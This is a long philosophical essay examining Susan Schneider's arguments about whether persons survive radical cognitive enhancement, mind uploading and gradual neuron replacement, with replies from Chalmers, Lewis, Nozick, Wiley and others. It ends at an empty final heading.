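# Susan Schneider's essays on transhumanism, cognitive enhancement and the nature of persons

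## What do the essays ask about enhancement, and which theory of persons do they test?

Susan Schneider is a philosopher of mind who in 2008 and 2009 wrote several essays on transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to extend human mental and physical capacities far beyond their present limits. Arguments about enhancement in those years tended to concern its risks, its fairness and its effect on human dignity. Schneider raised the prior question of whether a person who set out to enhance herself would still exist once the process was complete. Her concern was radical enhancement, meaning changes to the brain or body that, singly or together, produce a being whose abilities are no longer clearly human. She argued that transhumanists cannot recommend such enhancement without a theory of what a person is, and that the theory most of them hold faces problems in just the cases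 they care about. She did not argue that nobody could survive radical enhancement.

### The texts

Schneider (2008) first set out the argument in "Future Minds: Transhumanism, Cognitive Enhancement and the Nature of Persons", a working paper dated 1 July 2008 and posted by the University of Pennsylvania, where she was an assistant professor. She gave a talk under the same title to the university's philosophers that September. According to its heading, the paper was to appear in a "Penn Bioethics Reader". That book was published as Ravitsky, Fiester and Caplan's *The Penn Center guide to bioethics* (2009), and its contents list has a single chapter by Schneider, under the original title. So the "Cognitive Enhancement and the Nature of Persons" that some bibliographies date to 2009 is the same essay with a shortened title, though the editors may have changed its wording.

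The other main text is "Mindscan: Transcending and Enhancing the Human Brain" (2009), a seventeen-page chapter in *Science Fiction and Philosophy*, a collection that Schneider edited. She takes her thought experiment from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. An adaptation of the chapter later won the Future of Bioethics Essay Award of the Swiss Society for Biomedical Ethics, according to a notice from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), where Schneider was a fellow. The passage printed with the notice matches the end of the working paper almost word for word. The essays are best read as versions of one argument, which she later carried into her 2019 book *Artificial You*.

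### Transhumanism and an imagined life

Schneider introduces the movement through its official statement, *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), written by a group of twenty-two. She reprints the 1998 wording, which has seven articles. The group expects technology to change humanity radically, and thinks it might let people redesign ageing, the limits of human and artificial intellects, "unchosen psychology", suffering, and confinement to the Earth. They think openness to new technology will serve people better than bans, but they grant that a disaster or war involving advanced technologies could end intelligent life. They call for research and public debate, and extend their concern to all sentient beings, including artificial ones.

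The Declaration's fourth article is the one relevant to Schneider's question. It states that people who wish to extend their own capacities have a moral right to do so, and adds, "We seek personal growth beyond our current biological limitations." Growth requires the same person to exist at the beginning and the end. The quoted sentence is missing from the version that the board of Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation, adopted in March 2009. That version supports wide personal choice about enhancement, which is a safer position because people can have a right to do what would be bad for them.

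The aspiration remained in *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom 2003), a long companion to the Declaration. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in 1998, wrote it with the help of close to a hundred contributors. He defines posthumans as possible future beings whose basic capacities so far exceed those of present humans that they are no longer unambiguously human by current standards. Many transhumanists, he writes, want lives that would sooner or later require "growing into posthuman persons". He names three kinds of posthuman: a wholly synthetic artificial intelligence, an enhanced upload, and a biological human who has accumulated many smaller augmentations. Uploading means scanning a brain and running the same computations on a computer. He also thinks that a very long, healthy life might be enough to make someone posthuman if they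 kept gaining memories, skills and intelligence.

Schneider turns this into a biography written in the second person. It begins in 2025, seventeen years after she was writing. You are fond of technology and buy enhancements as they become available, first a mobile internet connection for your retina and then extra neural circuitry for your working memory. You are now a cyborg. By 2040 nanotechnological therapies are lengthening your life, and you continue to add enhancements. In 2060, after many small alterations, you are posthuman. You think faster and see connections you could never have made before. Unenhanced people, the "Naturals", seem intellectually disabled to you. You have little in common with them, but as a transhumanist you defend their right to stay as they are. By 2600 you are a superintelligence, able to outperform the best human brains in practically every field, including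 scientific creativity and social skills, and you differ from an artificial intelligence of standard design only in your origin.

Schneider notes that transhumanists dispute the details of this timetable. Some expect a sudden leap to superintelligence within a few decades, while others expect slow progress. Her argument does not depend on the dates, because it requires only that no single purchase looks like a decision to die, and that the being at the end has almost nothing in common with the person who bought the retinal connection.

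### What it takes to survive

Whether you have lived through all this is a question about numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing, as opposed to being exactly alike. Two espresso machines from the same production line may match in every detail, but they are still two machines. A machine can also change and remain the same machine. In Schneider's example, the barista at your favourite café switches off the espresso machine. It has lost the property of being on, but everyone would say it is the same machine. If it melts, it no longer exists, and what remains is not an espresso machine. Philosophers explain the difference in terms of essential properties, which a thing cannot lose without ceasing to exist.

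With that in hand, the core argument runs as follows.

1. People choose radical enhancement, at least in large part, for the sake of their own personal development.
2. An enhancement develops or benefits you only if you survive it. Otherwise somebody else enjoys the sharper mind and the fitter body.
3. You survive it only if it removes none of your essential properties.
4. So the case for enhancing needs an account of which properties those are. It needs a theory of persons.

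Schneider writes that undergoing an enhancement you know would remove one of your essential properties would be "tantamount to suicide", however impressive the resulting creature.

The third premise is close to being true by definition, and it is weaker than it looks because it makes keeping every essential property necessary for survival, but not sufficient. Two things can share an essential property, as the two espresso machines presumably do. A theory that identifies what you cannot lose therefore doesn't yet explain what makes a later being you, and the copying cases depend on that gap.

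The first premise is the most open to objection. Schneider states it carefully, calling one's own development "one key factor" in the decision. Someone might enhance to cure a disease that kills other people, or because she thinks the universe would be better with more intelligence in it, and these reasons would hold even if she did not survive. But transhumanists usually present enhancement as something people want for their own benefit. When Bostrom describes what people hope for from a posthuman life, he lists unlimited youth, freedom from petty irritation, and a greater capacity for love and for art.

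One could doubt the fourth step because people sleep, go through adolescence and drink coffee without any theory of persons. Implants are presumably different because we have a settled practice of treating someone as the same person after these ordinary changes, but not after the new ones. Schneider considers a reader who is tired of metaphysics and would rather let social convention settle who counts as the same person. She answers that not every convention deserves acceptance, and that it is hard to choose among conventions without some view of what persons are. That seems right, but it shows only that the question is hard to avoid, not that it has an answer. Opponents of enhancement also rely on conceptions of the person, often without spelling them out, and Schneider asks them to check whether those conceptions support what they forbid.

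### Four theories of the person

Schneider lists four leading theories of what a person is, and they have different implications for whether someone in 2025 should buy an enhancement.

According to what Schneider calls the ego theory, you are essentially a soul or non-physical mind, which can outlast the body. Enhancement is then safe if the enhanced body keeps the same soul. Many religious critics of enhancement hold a view like this, but Schneider points out that it doesn't by itself support their position, because a soul might stay with its body through radical changes. Bostrom makes a similar point about uploading and cryonics, the freezing of the legally dead in the hope of reviving them, and mentions that the Dalai Lama, when asked, did not rule out reincarnation into a computer. The practical difficulty is that nobody knows how to check where a soul has gone.

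According to the psychological continuity theory, a person persists through links of memory, character and other mental features. The theory goes back to John Locke, who stressed memory and the ability to reflect on oneself. On this view, a surgeon could replace any amount of your tissue and you would still exist, provided that your memories and overall psychological make-up were preserved.

Materialism implies nearly the opposite. On this view, you are essentially the matter that composes you, so an enhancement must leave that matter alone. Materialism in this sense is a claim about what makes you the person you are, and someone who believes that everything in the world is physical can still reject it.

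The no-self view is that there is no underlying self whose survival could be at stake. Schneider connects it with the Buddha, with David Hume, who found only bundles of impressions and no self that had them, with Friedrich Nietzsche, who considered the "I" a fiction of grammar, and with the twentieth-century philosopher Derek Parfit. If they are right, the core argument does not apply, because there was never a person for the enhancement to destroy. You might still enhance because you want your "closest continuent", the later being most closely continuous with you, to have a higher form of consciousness. This position is coherent, though it requires giving up talk of personal growth, and Schneider reports that at least one prominent transhumanist, the sociologist James Hughes, holds it.

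### From the mind as a program to the person as a pattern

Schneider argues that most transhumanists belong with the second theory because they generally accept cognitive science's computational theory of mind, the view that the mind is the program running on the brain's hardware. "Program" here means the algorithm that the brain computes, which cognitive scientists could in principle discover. The same algorithm can run on different hardware. If silicon parts processed information just as the original neurons did, the computation would continue, and so, on this theory, would the mind. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, and Bostrom calls it substrate independence. Anyone who accepts it will find it odd to say that a person must be carbon-based.

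Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and writer on whom Schneider mostly draws, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. In *Who am I?*, Kurzweil (2002) first suggests that he is the collection of molecules in his body and brain. But most cells are replaced within weeks, and even neurons, which last longer, exchange their molecules. If he were those particles, he would be a different thing from the Kurzweil of a month ago. He argues that the way the particles are organised is what persists. He compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which can last for years even though the water changes every millisecond. Schneider quotes a nearly identical passage from his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, where he names the view patternism.

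According to patternism, the computational version of the psychological continuity theory, a person is essentially the pattern of information processing in her brain. Schneider says this pattern includes attention, memories, the sensory systems and the way the brain integrates them, the circuitry behind general reasoning, and, overall, the algorithm that all of this computes.

Neither argument fully supports that conclusion. Kurzweil's point about molecules refutes the claim that you are one particular set of particles, but not the view that you are a living brain or organism, a material thing that replaces its matter bit by bit. The computational theory explains what minds are and how they work. It does not settle whether two machines running the same program would be the same person, and getting from "my mind is a program" to "I am that program" takes a further premise. Kurzweil himself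 was uneasy. In the 2002 piece, he next asked what happens if somebody copies the pattern, and he ended without an answer.

Schneider's only evidence that transhumanists hold this view is Kurzweil and one passage of the FAQ, so how widely they hold it is also open to question. The passage is some evidence of a shared view, because Bostrom meant the FAQ to state a broad consensus. He calls it "a widely accepted position" that two conditions are enough for you to survive. The first is that you keep certain patterns of information, including your memories, your values and attitudes, and your emotional tendencies. The second is causal continuity, which means that what you were earlier helps to bring about what you are later. On this view, if both conditions are met, it matters little whether you run on a chip or on the "gray, cheesy lump inside your skull", assuming you would be conscious on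 either.

Schneider calls this a clear appeal to patternism. Bostrom's passage is somewhat more guarded than the part she quotes. Just before those lines, he says that philosophers still debate when identity would survive an uploading that destroys the original brain. Elsewhere in the FAQ he says that the problems of personal identity remain unresolved, which Schneider does quote at the end of her essay. His list is also less detailed than hers. A new sense, or a retinal link to the internet, might leave all your values and memories in place but still alter the sensory architecture that she counts as part of the pattern. How much change a person can survive therefore depends a good deal on which list the patternist adopts.

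The second condition matters even more for the objections from copying. If a being with exactly your memories and character formed by chance on a distant planet, it would have your pattern, but nothing in your life would have helped to produce it, so by the FAQ's standard it would not be you. Schneider's own definition mentions only the pattern, so it is hard to see how it would exclude this being. A transhumanist who accepts the FAQ's standard therefore has one more reply to these objections than the patternist in her essay. That reply may not help much, since Bostrom thinks that uploading can satisfy both conditions, and the memories of a duplicate built from a scan of your brain would come from you.

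## Is an exact copy of your mind still you?

If a person needs only links of memory and character to persist, you should survive uploading as the person in the computer. The philosopher Eric Olson explains that your mental states would cause and resemble that person's, much as yesterday's states cause and resemble today's. Schneider objects that a scan could produce such a person and leave you where you were.

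### The astronaut

In her 2008 essay, Schneider adapts a case from Parfit. It is 2080 and you are an astronaut with a mission on a distant planet. NASA's scientists will scan your brain and record every detail of its computational configuration. The scan will destroy your brain, but a supercomputer will store the pattern, and a new brain with the same configuration will soon form on the planet from different matter. Like Kurzweil, you think you are a pattern, so losing the old brain doesn't trouble you. Schneider asks whether you should go.

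Schneider thinks you would not survive the trip. Her reasoning has four steps.

1. If this procedure is possible, so is one in which the scan records your brain without destroying it.
2. In that case the person on the planet is not you, because you are still on Earth.
3. Whether some other creature lives or dies is not essential to who a person is.
4. So the person on the planet is not you even when the scan does destroy your brain.

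A person with an exact copy of your mind has exactly your pattern. Schneider concludes that having the same pattern as you is not enough to make someone you, and that patternism is therefore false.

The harmless scan alone shows that having the astronaut's pattern isn't enough to make someone the astronaut. If two people are each identical to a third, they are identical to each other. So if the person on Earth and the person on the planet were both the astronaut who entered the scanner, they would be one person. They plainly aren't, since one could break a leg while the other went for a walk. The further claim that you die in the destructive scan depends on the premise that another creature's life or death is not essential to who you are.

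Schneider says you don't need any particular theory of personal identity to see that you would die, and she calls the idea that you would survive "flat out contradictory". This is too strong, because at least two well-known theories let the astronaut survive without contradiction, though both have drawbacks.

### Two ways to keep the astronaut alive

Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), proposed that a later being is you if it is continuous enough with you and nothing else is equally or more continuous. If the scan spares your brain, the person on Earth has your body as well as your pattern, so that person is your closest continuer. If the scan destroys your brain, the person on the other planet has no rival and may be close enough to be you. Nozick thus rejects the premise that other creatures' fates are irrelevant to whether you survive. Schneider uses almost the same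 phrase, "closest continuent", for a successor who might not be you, but she doesn't discuss his theory.

One of Nozick's examples makes the idea attractive. After the Nazis drive out the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers, a few members go on meeting in Istanbul. They believe the others are dead and regard themselves as the Vienna Circle. Then they learn that a larger group has been meeting in America all along. It seems reasonable to say that the Istanbul group was not the Vienna Circle after all, even though the American group made no difference to its meetings.

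This is harder to say about a person. Suppose the scanner malfunctions and leaves the astronaut's brain intact, and nobody on the planet knows. The woman who wakes up there is the same, atom for atom, as she would have been if the machine had worked. On Nozick's theory, she has lived for decades if it worked and is a few minutes old if it didn't. These would have to be two different women, because nobody could have been someone else. So whether a machine on Earth malfunctioned would determine which person wakes up on another planet.

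The philosopher David Chalmers, who is far friendlier to uploading than Schneider is, also balks at this. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, sets out the argument from Chalmers's 2010 paper on the subject. A harmless scan of a man called Dave leaves two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. Chalmers grants that it is natural to take BioDave to be Dave. Killing BioDave afterwards could not then turn DigiDave into Dave, or identity would be "unacceptably extrinsic". (Chalmers also has an argument for the opposite conclusion, which starts from gradual replacement.)

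David Lewis offered a different solution in "Survival and Identity" (1976). He held that a person is a series of momentary stages linked by mental continuity. If the scan spares the brain, two such series share all their stages up to the scan and then separate, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On this view, two astronauts shared one body when they entered the scanner. One stayed on Earth and the other went to the planet, and they were never the same person. If the scan destroys the brain, there is only one series, and it continues on the planet.

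Lewis can therefore accept Schneider's premise about other creatures' fates, because the series that reaches the planet has the same past whether or not anyone is left on Earth. He denies that you are on Earth and nowhere else, because "you" did not refer to only one person before the scan. A drawback of this view is that the number of people who walked into the scanner depends on what the machine did next.

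This defence also has a gap. Many philosophers who think of objects as series of stages allow any stages to make up an object, including the first half of a trout's life and the second half of a turkey's. As Goldwater points out, nobody concludes that the trout became a turkey. Likewise, an object made of your early stages and an upload's later ones may exist without your having become the upload. Lewis counts a series as a person only if its stages have the right kind of mental link, so whether this one is a person depends on whether copying provides such a link. Believers in psychological continuity can use his theory to describe the copying cases consistently, but it offers doubters no reason to accept that copying preserves a person.

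### Jake Sullivan in the scanner

Schneider's 2009 chapter draws on a novel that begins with a scan meant to leave the original person alive. She retells the story in *Artificial You*, in a passage excerpted by the magazine Nautilus. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour that could kill him at any moment. A company called Immortex offers to upload his brain's configuration and "transfer" it to an android body modelled on his own, with backups in case of accident. He signs papers that give the android his possessions and legal identity. The original Jake will live out his days on the moon, in a comfortable colony for people who have had the same procedure.

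Jake lies in the scanning tube and looks forward to his new life. A few seconds later a doctor tells him he can come out. He pats his chest, finds it soft and breathing, and realises that he still has the tumour and that somebody else has received the cure.

Schneider's reduplication problem is that a pattern can be copied, and patternism then counts two beings as one person. Both feel continuous with the man who entered the tube and may claim to be Jake, but she says they are no more the same person than identical twins are. Later in the novel there are many copies, all convinced that they are the original.

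A patternist might object that Jake's and the android's patterns have differed since the first second, because Jake is horrified and the android presumably isn't. But everyone's pattern changes from second to second, so if any change ended a person, nobody would survive. Once the patternist allows a pattern to change and still count as the same one, both Jake and the android again qualify as the original Jake.

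In the abstract of her 2009 chapter, *Mindscan*, Schneider suggests that your pattern may be essential to you but not sufficient for a complete account of your identity. In the book extract, she proposes adding spatiotemporal continuity, an unbroken path through space and time. If you plot an ordinary person's location against time, you get a continuous line, which philosophers call a spacetime worm. Jake's line runs into the laboratory, out again, and on to the moon. For the android to be Jake, his line would have to run for 42 years and then jump to another place. Schneider concludes that the man on the moon is Jake and that the android is an impostor who doesn't know it.

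The addition preserves the idea that a person has something to do with a pattern, but it rules out every kind of uploading as a way to survive. Schneider remarks that if the Immortex salesman had mentioned it, only people who wanted a replacement for themselves would have signed up.

It is less clear that continuity solves the reduplication problem in general. It works in Jake's case because only one candidate has a continuous path back to the man in the tube. But suppose surgeons divide a brain and put each half in a new body, and each half is enough to sustain the patient's memories and character. If both resulting people have the pattern, continuity can't settle which one is the patient, because both have an unbroken path back. One could add that a person survives only if there is no rival candidate, but that makes survival depend on what happens to someone else, which Schneider's 2008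 argument rules out.

Whether uploading breaks continuity depends on what has to move continuously. The data from a scan travel from the laboratory to the android, along a cable or as a signal, so if Jake could exist for a while as a signal, his path would have no gap. Goldwater gives a good reason to resist this idea when he discusses whether a faxed letter is a material thing. The letter would have to consist first of paper, then of a nearly weightless signal that can approach the speed of light, and then of paper again. Material objects can change their parts, but they don't seem able to change in this way. So the continuity requirement excludes uploading, provided that a person is a material object.

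### Can a person move the way Yale did?

Schneider and the philosopher Joseph Corabi directed the point about continuity at Chalmers in *Metaphysics of Uploading* (2012), a paper for a symposium on his work. They raised the same objection to gradual uploading, but it is easiest to see in the instant kind that destroys the brain. At one moment you would be in Australia in a biological body, and at the next you would be in the United States as an upload, without having passed through anywhere in between. They argued that objects do not behave like that, at least if an object is a substance that underlies its properties rather than a bundle of them.

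In *The Singularity*, his reply to the symposium, Chalmers answered that some objects do move from one place to another without crossing the space between. His example is Yale University, which he says moved from Wethersfield to New Haven in 1713. He supposes that it moved at the moment somebody issued a decree. (The trustees in fact chose New Haven in 1716, but the example works with any such decree.) He adds that a university could temporarily exist in both places or in neither. An electronic database can also leave one machine and appear on another.

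This refutes the rule that no object can jump, but it doesn't show that people can. Chalmers anticipates this and asks what the relevant difference would be. One possible difference is that people are fundamental entities and universities are not. But Corabi and Schneider meant their argument to work for materialists, who don't regard people as fundamental. And if people are fundamental because they are non-physical souls, we have little reason to expect souls to obey the rules for physical things.

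That leaves out the most natural option for a materialist, which is that persons are like cats. A cat is not a fundamental entity either, but nobody can move it by decree. People can move Yale that way because its identity depends largely on charters, trustees and general recognition, all of which they can change with a vote. The same goes for the Vienna Circle. If two colleges both claimed to be Yale, a court could settle the matter, and there might be nothing more to find out. A ruling does not seem able to settle whether the man who gets out of the scanner with his tumour is Jake. If persons are like cats, Corabi and Schneider's argument survives Chalmers's example, though in a narrower form. They then have to show that persons are like cats and not like databases, which believers in uploading deny. Chalmers himself finds survival through destructive uploading conceivable but is far from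 sure that it could happen in the actual world.

### Chess games and novels

In *The Philosophy of 'Her'*, a *New York Times* essay, Schneider (2014) discusses a film in which a man called Theodore falls in love with a computer program, and asks whether people could upload themselves to join such a partner. She again appeals to continuity and copying. Physical objects follow continuous paths and, as a rule, occupy one place at a time. An uploaded Theodore would do neither, so she thinks it more likely that he never uploaded at all.

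In *Response to Susan Schneider's The Philosophy of 'Her'*, Keith Wiley (2014), who writes about mind uploading, rejects the starting point. Schneider had written that few humans would want to join the program, because uploading would end their consciousness. Wiley first objects that only a survey could show what the public wants, and that she presumes people already accept her thesis. This misses her point, because she was describing what follows if only biological organisms can be conscious. His main objection is much better. He argues that a mind is not a physical object but information that a physical thing carries, so rules about how physical things move do not apply to it. He adds that it doesn't matter that minds change while data sit still, because a record groove stores a changing sound in a fixed shape.

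Wiley compares uploading a mind to copying a half-finished chess game onto two new boards. The first board is then cleared, and the two games continue differently. Wiley thinks it absurd to say that the original game ended merely because it has two continuations. In his view, it split into two games with equal claims to be the original. The claims of all the games would still be equal if the first board stayed in play, because a game is a sequence of positions, not a set of wooden pieces. He concludes that the Theodore in the brain and the Theodore in the computer have equal claims to be Theodore, and that favouring the one in the brain is a prejudice. The one in the brain feels that the upload failed and the one in the computer feels that it worked, and Wiley thinks both are right.

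Favoring the original body would be a prejudice if bodily continuity had no bearing on identity, which is the point in dispute. Even if the original and the copy have equal claims to be the earlier person, it doesn't follow that both are identical to that person. If a chess game is continued on two boards and ends differently on each, there are two games. They can't both be numerically identical to the earlier game, unless Wiley follows Lewis and says that two games shared their opening moves. The same choice arises for "branching identity", the model Wiley prefers in a later essay, *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*. The answer also hardly matters for chess, because continuing on one board rather than another is no better or worse for a game.

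Mandik (2015), in *Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy*, avoids the problem of splitting by comparing a person to a novel. William Gibson's *Neuromancer* is one novel, however many hardback and paperback copies are printed. If a person is like a novel, Jake and the android are two copies of one person, and surviving by upload is like Gibson emailing a manuscript to his publisher. On this view the person is in two places at once, so there is no need to choose which of the two is the real person.

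The philosopher Pete Mandik supports the comparison by pointing out that much of mental life is general. You can want a sloop without wanting a particular sloop, and the experience of red can be exactly the same on two occasions. This seems a weak basis for the comparison, since two strangers can want a sloop in just the same way without sharing a mind.

 

Mandik claims only that these facts open up the possibility, and he regards the dispute over uploading as a stalemate. He also notes that in a 2014 version of their paper, Corabi and Schneider's only objection to abstract persons was that the idea violates deep intuitions about what persons are. He sees no reason to trust such intuitions without an independent check.

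Goldwater argues that a mind can be uploaded only if it is abstract, as a novel is. Any accurate copy of a novel preserves the novel, but a painting is lost when its canvas burns, however good the reproductions. Sending information always makes another copy at the far end, as a fax machine does while the original sheet stays in the tray, so if people are like paintings, an upload is a reproduction of the person.

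The same distinction bears on the philosopher Mark Walker's defence of uploading. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker (2011) argues that it raises no harder problems of identity than the stories of bodily transfer that philosophers already discuss. But when Locke imagines a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body, or later writers imagine a brain transplant, the thing that holds the memories moves with them. Uploading sends only a copy of the memories, as a fax sends only a copy of a letter.

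### Programs and the things that run them

Schneider has a better answer to Mandik than the appeal to intuition. It appears in *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future*, a chapter they wrote together to set out their opposing views. She argues that a program, in the sense of an algorithm, is like an equation. It has no location, causes nothing, and does not change or exist in time. But a mind causes things, as when a decision makes an arm move, and anyone can tell by introspection that time is passing. So a mind is not a program. At most it is an instance of a program, a particular physical thing running it, as your brain may be.

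This challenges the idea patternism began from, that the mind is the brain's software. Even if cognitive science is right that thinking is computation, it is the computer that thinks, not the algorithm. Schneider had long been unhappy with the standard view. Ratneshwar, in *Science Fiction and Philosophy*, a University of Pennsylvania article about the 2009 collection, quotes her as saying that cognitive science's conception of persons needed a lot of philosophical work.

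Mandik could reply that novels don't fit Schneider's definition of the abstract very well either, since Gibson wrote *Neuromancer* at a particular time and it presumably influenced people. Mandik is wary of the word "abstract" for this kind of reason, and uses it mainly to mean that a story can outlast any particular paper and ink. A person might be repeatable in that looser sense without being as inert as an equation.

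But the comparison with a novel fails for pain. One copy of a novel can be a hardback and another a paperback without contradiction, because the binding belongs to the copy and not to the story. If Jake has a headache on the moon and the android feels fine, the headache must belong to Jake, the instance, because a single mind shared by both would have a headache and also not have one. His fear of the tumour and his hope of being rid of it, which were his reasons for buying the scan, also belong to the instance.

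Even so, calling a mind an instance of a program does not quite settle the case against uploading. Engineers can move a running program from one server to another without shutting it down, and they ordinarily say the same process is now running on a different machine. If they are right, an instance can change its hardware. Schneider would reply that an instance is a physical object and must follow a continuous path like any other. That reply depends on the continuity requirement, which itself needs a reason to think that a mind belongs to one particular piece of hardware.

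## How much can a mind or brain change before the person is gone?

Most of the enhancements in the life Schneider imagines involve no copying. A surgeon operates on a brain that stays in its skull, and the question is whether the same person wakes up. Some operations change the pattern, as when a chip gives the patient new abilities, while others change only the material, as when artificial neurons do exactly what the old ones did. Schneider thinks patternism has trouble with both kinds.

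### The boy, the officer and the general

In Schneider's first case, a mild one, someone deletes a few of a chess player's memories to get rid of bad habits. She doubts that a patternist can be sure the player survives even this, and cites an example that the philosopher Thomas Reid published in 1785. A schoolmaster flogs a boy for robbing an orchard. The boy becomes an officer, captures an enemy flag, and still remembers the flogging. Later he becomes a general, who remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging.

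Suppose whether a later person is you depends on whether she remembers your experiences. An officer who remembers his boyhood is then the same person as the boy, and a general who remembers being that officer is the same person as the officer. But if the general has forgotten his boyhood, he is not the same person as the boy. This contradicts the transitivity of identity, which means that if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Schneider calls this "an abysmal result" and says that patternism, as it stands, is not really a theory of personal identity.

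The standard repair is to ask only for a chain of memories. The general remembers the officer's experiences and the officer remembered the boy's, and that is enough. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, gives Parfit's more general version, in which chains of similarity and causal dependence join your mental states to those of the later person. Two chains laid end to end make a longer chain, so transitivity is restored. (Parfit also requires that the chain not branch, because of the copying cases.)

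Reid's objection to the memory theory also applies to patternism, but in a different form. One lost memory need not matter much to a patternist, because the pattern, as Schneider defines it, also includes the senses, attention and reasoning, and the general has presumably kept most of these. But everyone's pattern keeps changing, so the patternist can require only a similar one. The boy may then be similar enough to the officer, and the officer to the general, without the boy being similar enough to the general. The same problem affects any theory that directly compares a person at two times and requires a good enough match. A chain of similar patterns connecting the boy to the general solves it, just as a chain of memories does for the memory theory.

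The repaired theory is very permissive, though. If each change is small enough, a chain of changes can lead from you to almost anything, including the superintelligence of 2600. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from his 2010 paper, accepts something close to this. He thinks it reasonable to hold that you survive if your cognitive system is overhauled one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage. The speed of change then matters a lot, since a transformation that would break the chain if it happened overnight might not break it if spread over a century.

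### Memory chips and missing memories

Schneider suggests a different repair, using dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a system's state changes over time. People normally survive the moment-to-moment changes in their brains. So by patternist standards, an enhancement should be safe if it alters the brain's computational or dynamical structure in a way that mimics natural change.

Schneider doubts that this would get transhumanists what they want, because becoming posthuman takes radical or unusual changes. She asks whether even a working-memory chip for a law student would break the pattern too sharply. Another of her examples is a new sense, such as echolocation.

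Whether an enhancement mimics natural change depends on what has to look natural. Some blind people learn to echolocate by clicking their tongues, so a brain can acquire something like a new sense through ordinary learning. If only the result has to look natural, an echolocation implant might pass. If the process does too, an implant that works as soon as the surgeon switches it on probably fails. Natural changes aren't always safe either. Many people would say that advanced dementia, a natural change, can destroy a person. To use the proposal, the patternist would first need to know which natural changes preserve someone, which is what she hoped it would tell her.

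Schneider describes a range of cases. At one end, tiny robots repair cells to slow the effects of ageing, which she thinks a patternist can clearly accept. At the other, someone erases your childhood memories, which she thinks clearly removes an essential property because so many memories are lost. Deleting chess habits is perhaps acceptable. Erasing a bad relationship, as in the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, is harder to judge. She worries that becoming superintelligent involves changes in this middle range.

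The case of the erased childhood memories is less clear than Schneider thinks. A woman who loses those memories overnight keeps her adult memories, character and skills, which link her strongly to who she was the day before. On the chain theory, she has probably survived. Most adults remember almost nothing of their first three years. Large losses of brain tissue need not look like death either. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, mention hemispherectomy, in which surgeons remove half of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy. Doctors and relatives say that the patient survived.

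The worry that many enhancements could together end the person is harder to dismiss. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider asks of someone who keeps adding brain chips over the years, "At what point will you even be you?" Turner and Schneider (2020) likewise warn in *Could You Merge With AI?* that radical changes to memory or personality could break psychological continuity, but neither text gives a threshold.

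There may be no definite answer. Weir illustrates Parfit's view by asking whether England after 1066 was the same nation as before. Once you know how much of the population, culture and politics continued, there may be nothing more to find out, and Parfit thinks the same is true of people. This is hard to believe about yourself. Weir imagines a surgeon replacing half of your brain with silicon, and it seems that either you will wake up or someone else will. Schneider relies on the same intuition when she turns from the pattern to the material.

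### One per cent at a time

Suppose that at each visit, your doctor replaces 1% of your neurons with silicon ones that perform the same computations. Your pattern stays the same throughout. Schneider's argument has five steps.

1. After the hundredth visit, your brain has your pattern but consists entirely of new matter, like the brain of the duplicate on the distant planet. The duplicate was not you, so the patient isn't you either.
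2. After the first visit, the patient is still you, because bodies replace their cells all the time.
3. After each visit in between, the patient is either you or a replica.
4. So there must be a critical percentage at which you cease to exist.
5. But a few cells could not make such a difference, so there is no critical percentage.

Schneider concludes that something is deeply wrong with patternism, but it is hard to see why patternism is to blame. A patternist says that the pattern is the same after every visit, so you are there after every visit, and Schneider rejects the first step. The series of visits is a problem only for someone who already accepts her verdict on the duplicate, so it adds nothing to that verdict as an argument against patternism.

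The first step also conflicts with Kurzweil's point about molecules, which Schneider accepts. In the Nautilus extract from *Artificial You*, she writes that if you were simply the physical stuff of your first-grade body, you would have ceased to exist some time ago. So entirely new matter can't be enough to make someone a replica. Unlike the duplicate, the patient also meets the continuity requirement she adds in the book, because the patient's brain never leaves the skull.

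A review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine objects that patternism with a continuity requirement gives no principled way to distinguish uploading from gradual, minor enhancements. This is a problem because the series of changes leads from a minor enhancement to a wholly artificial brain without any break.

The second step is plausible, but the reason given for it is not quite right. A living neuron takes in new molecules and builds them into its own structure, whereas the doctor replaces the whole neuron with a device. Perhaps the replacement makes no difference to survival, but it isn't something that happens to us all the time.

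The rest is a sorites argument, named after the Greek word for a heap. If you take one grain of sand from a heap, what's left always seems to be a heap, yet if you keep going you end up with a single grain. Nobody concludes from this that our idea of a heap is deeply flawed. Some philosophers say there is a sharp boundary that we can't know, in which case the fifth step is false. Claiming to know the critical percentage would be absurd, but that doesn't show that there isn't one. Others say there are borderline cases, in which case the third step is false.

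Chalmers uses the same series to argue for survival. A man called Dave has 1% of his brain replaced every month for 100 months. Call the result after *n* months Dave*ₙ*. If each Dave*ₙ*₊₁ is identical to Dave*ₙ*, then by transitivity Dave₁₀₀ is Dave. Chalmers and Schneider agree that no single replacement could make Dave a different person. Schneider finds a contradiction because she is sure that the person at the end is someone else. Chalmers does not share that certainty, so he concludes that Dave survives. He also argues that if losing one neuron could end a person, the everyday death of neurons might be killing us without our knowing it. He recognises that his argument from the series is a sorites, and that one could reply that Dave survives to a lesser and lesser degree, but he finds that hard to accept.

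Weir has a good objection to Chalmers's argument. He thinks he could survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since otherwise fairly common head injuries might also kill people without anyone noticing. It doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Silicon neurons, unlike Lego, keep the brain working, but that helps Chalmers only if continuity of function preserves the person, which is what he is trying to prove. Still, we can see what goes wrong with the Lego brain, because it stops working. With silicon neurons, an opponent has to say that Dave disappears while everything he does and says stays the same.

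### A working brain throughout

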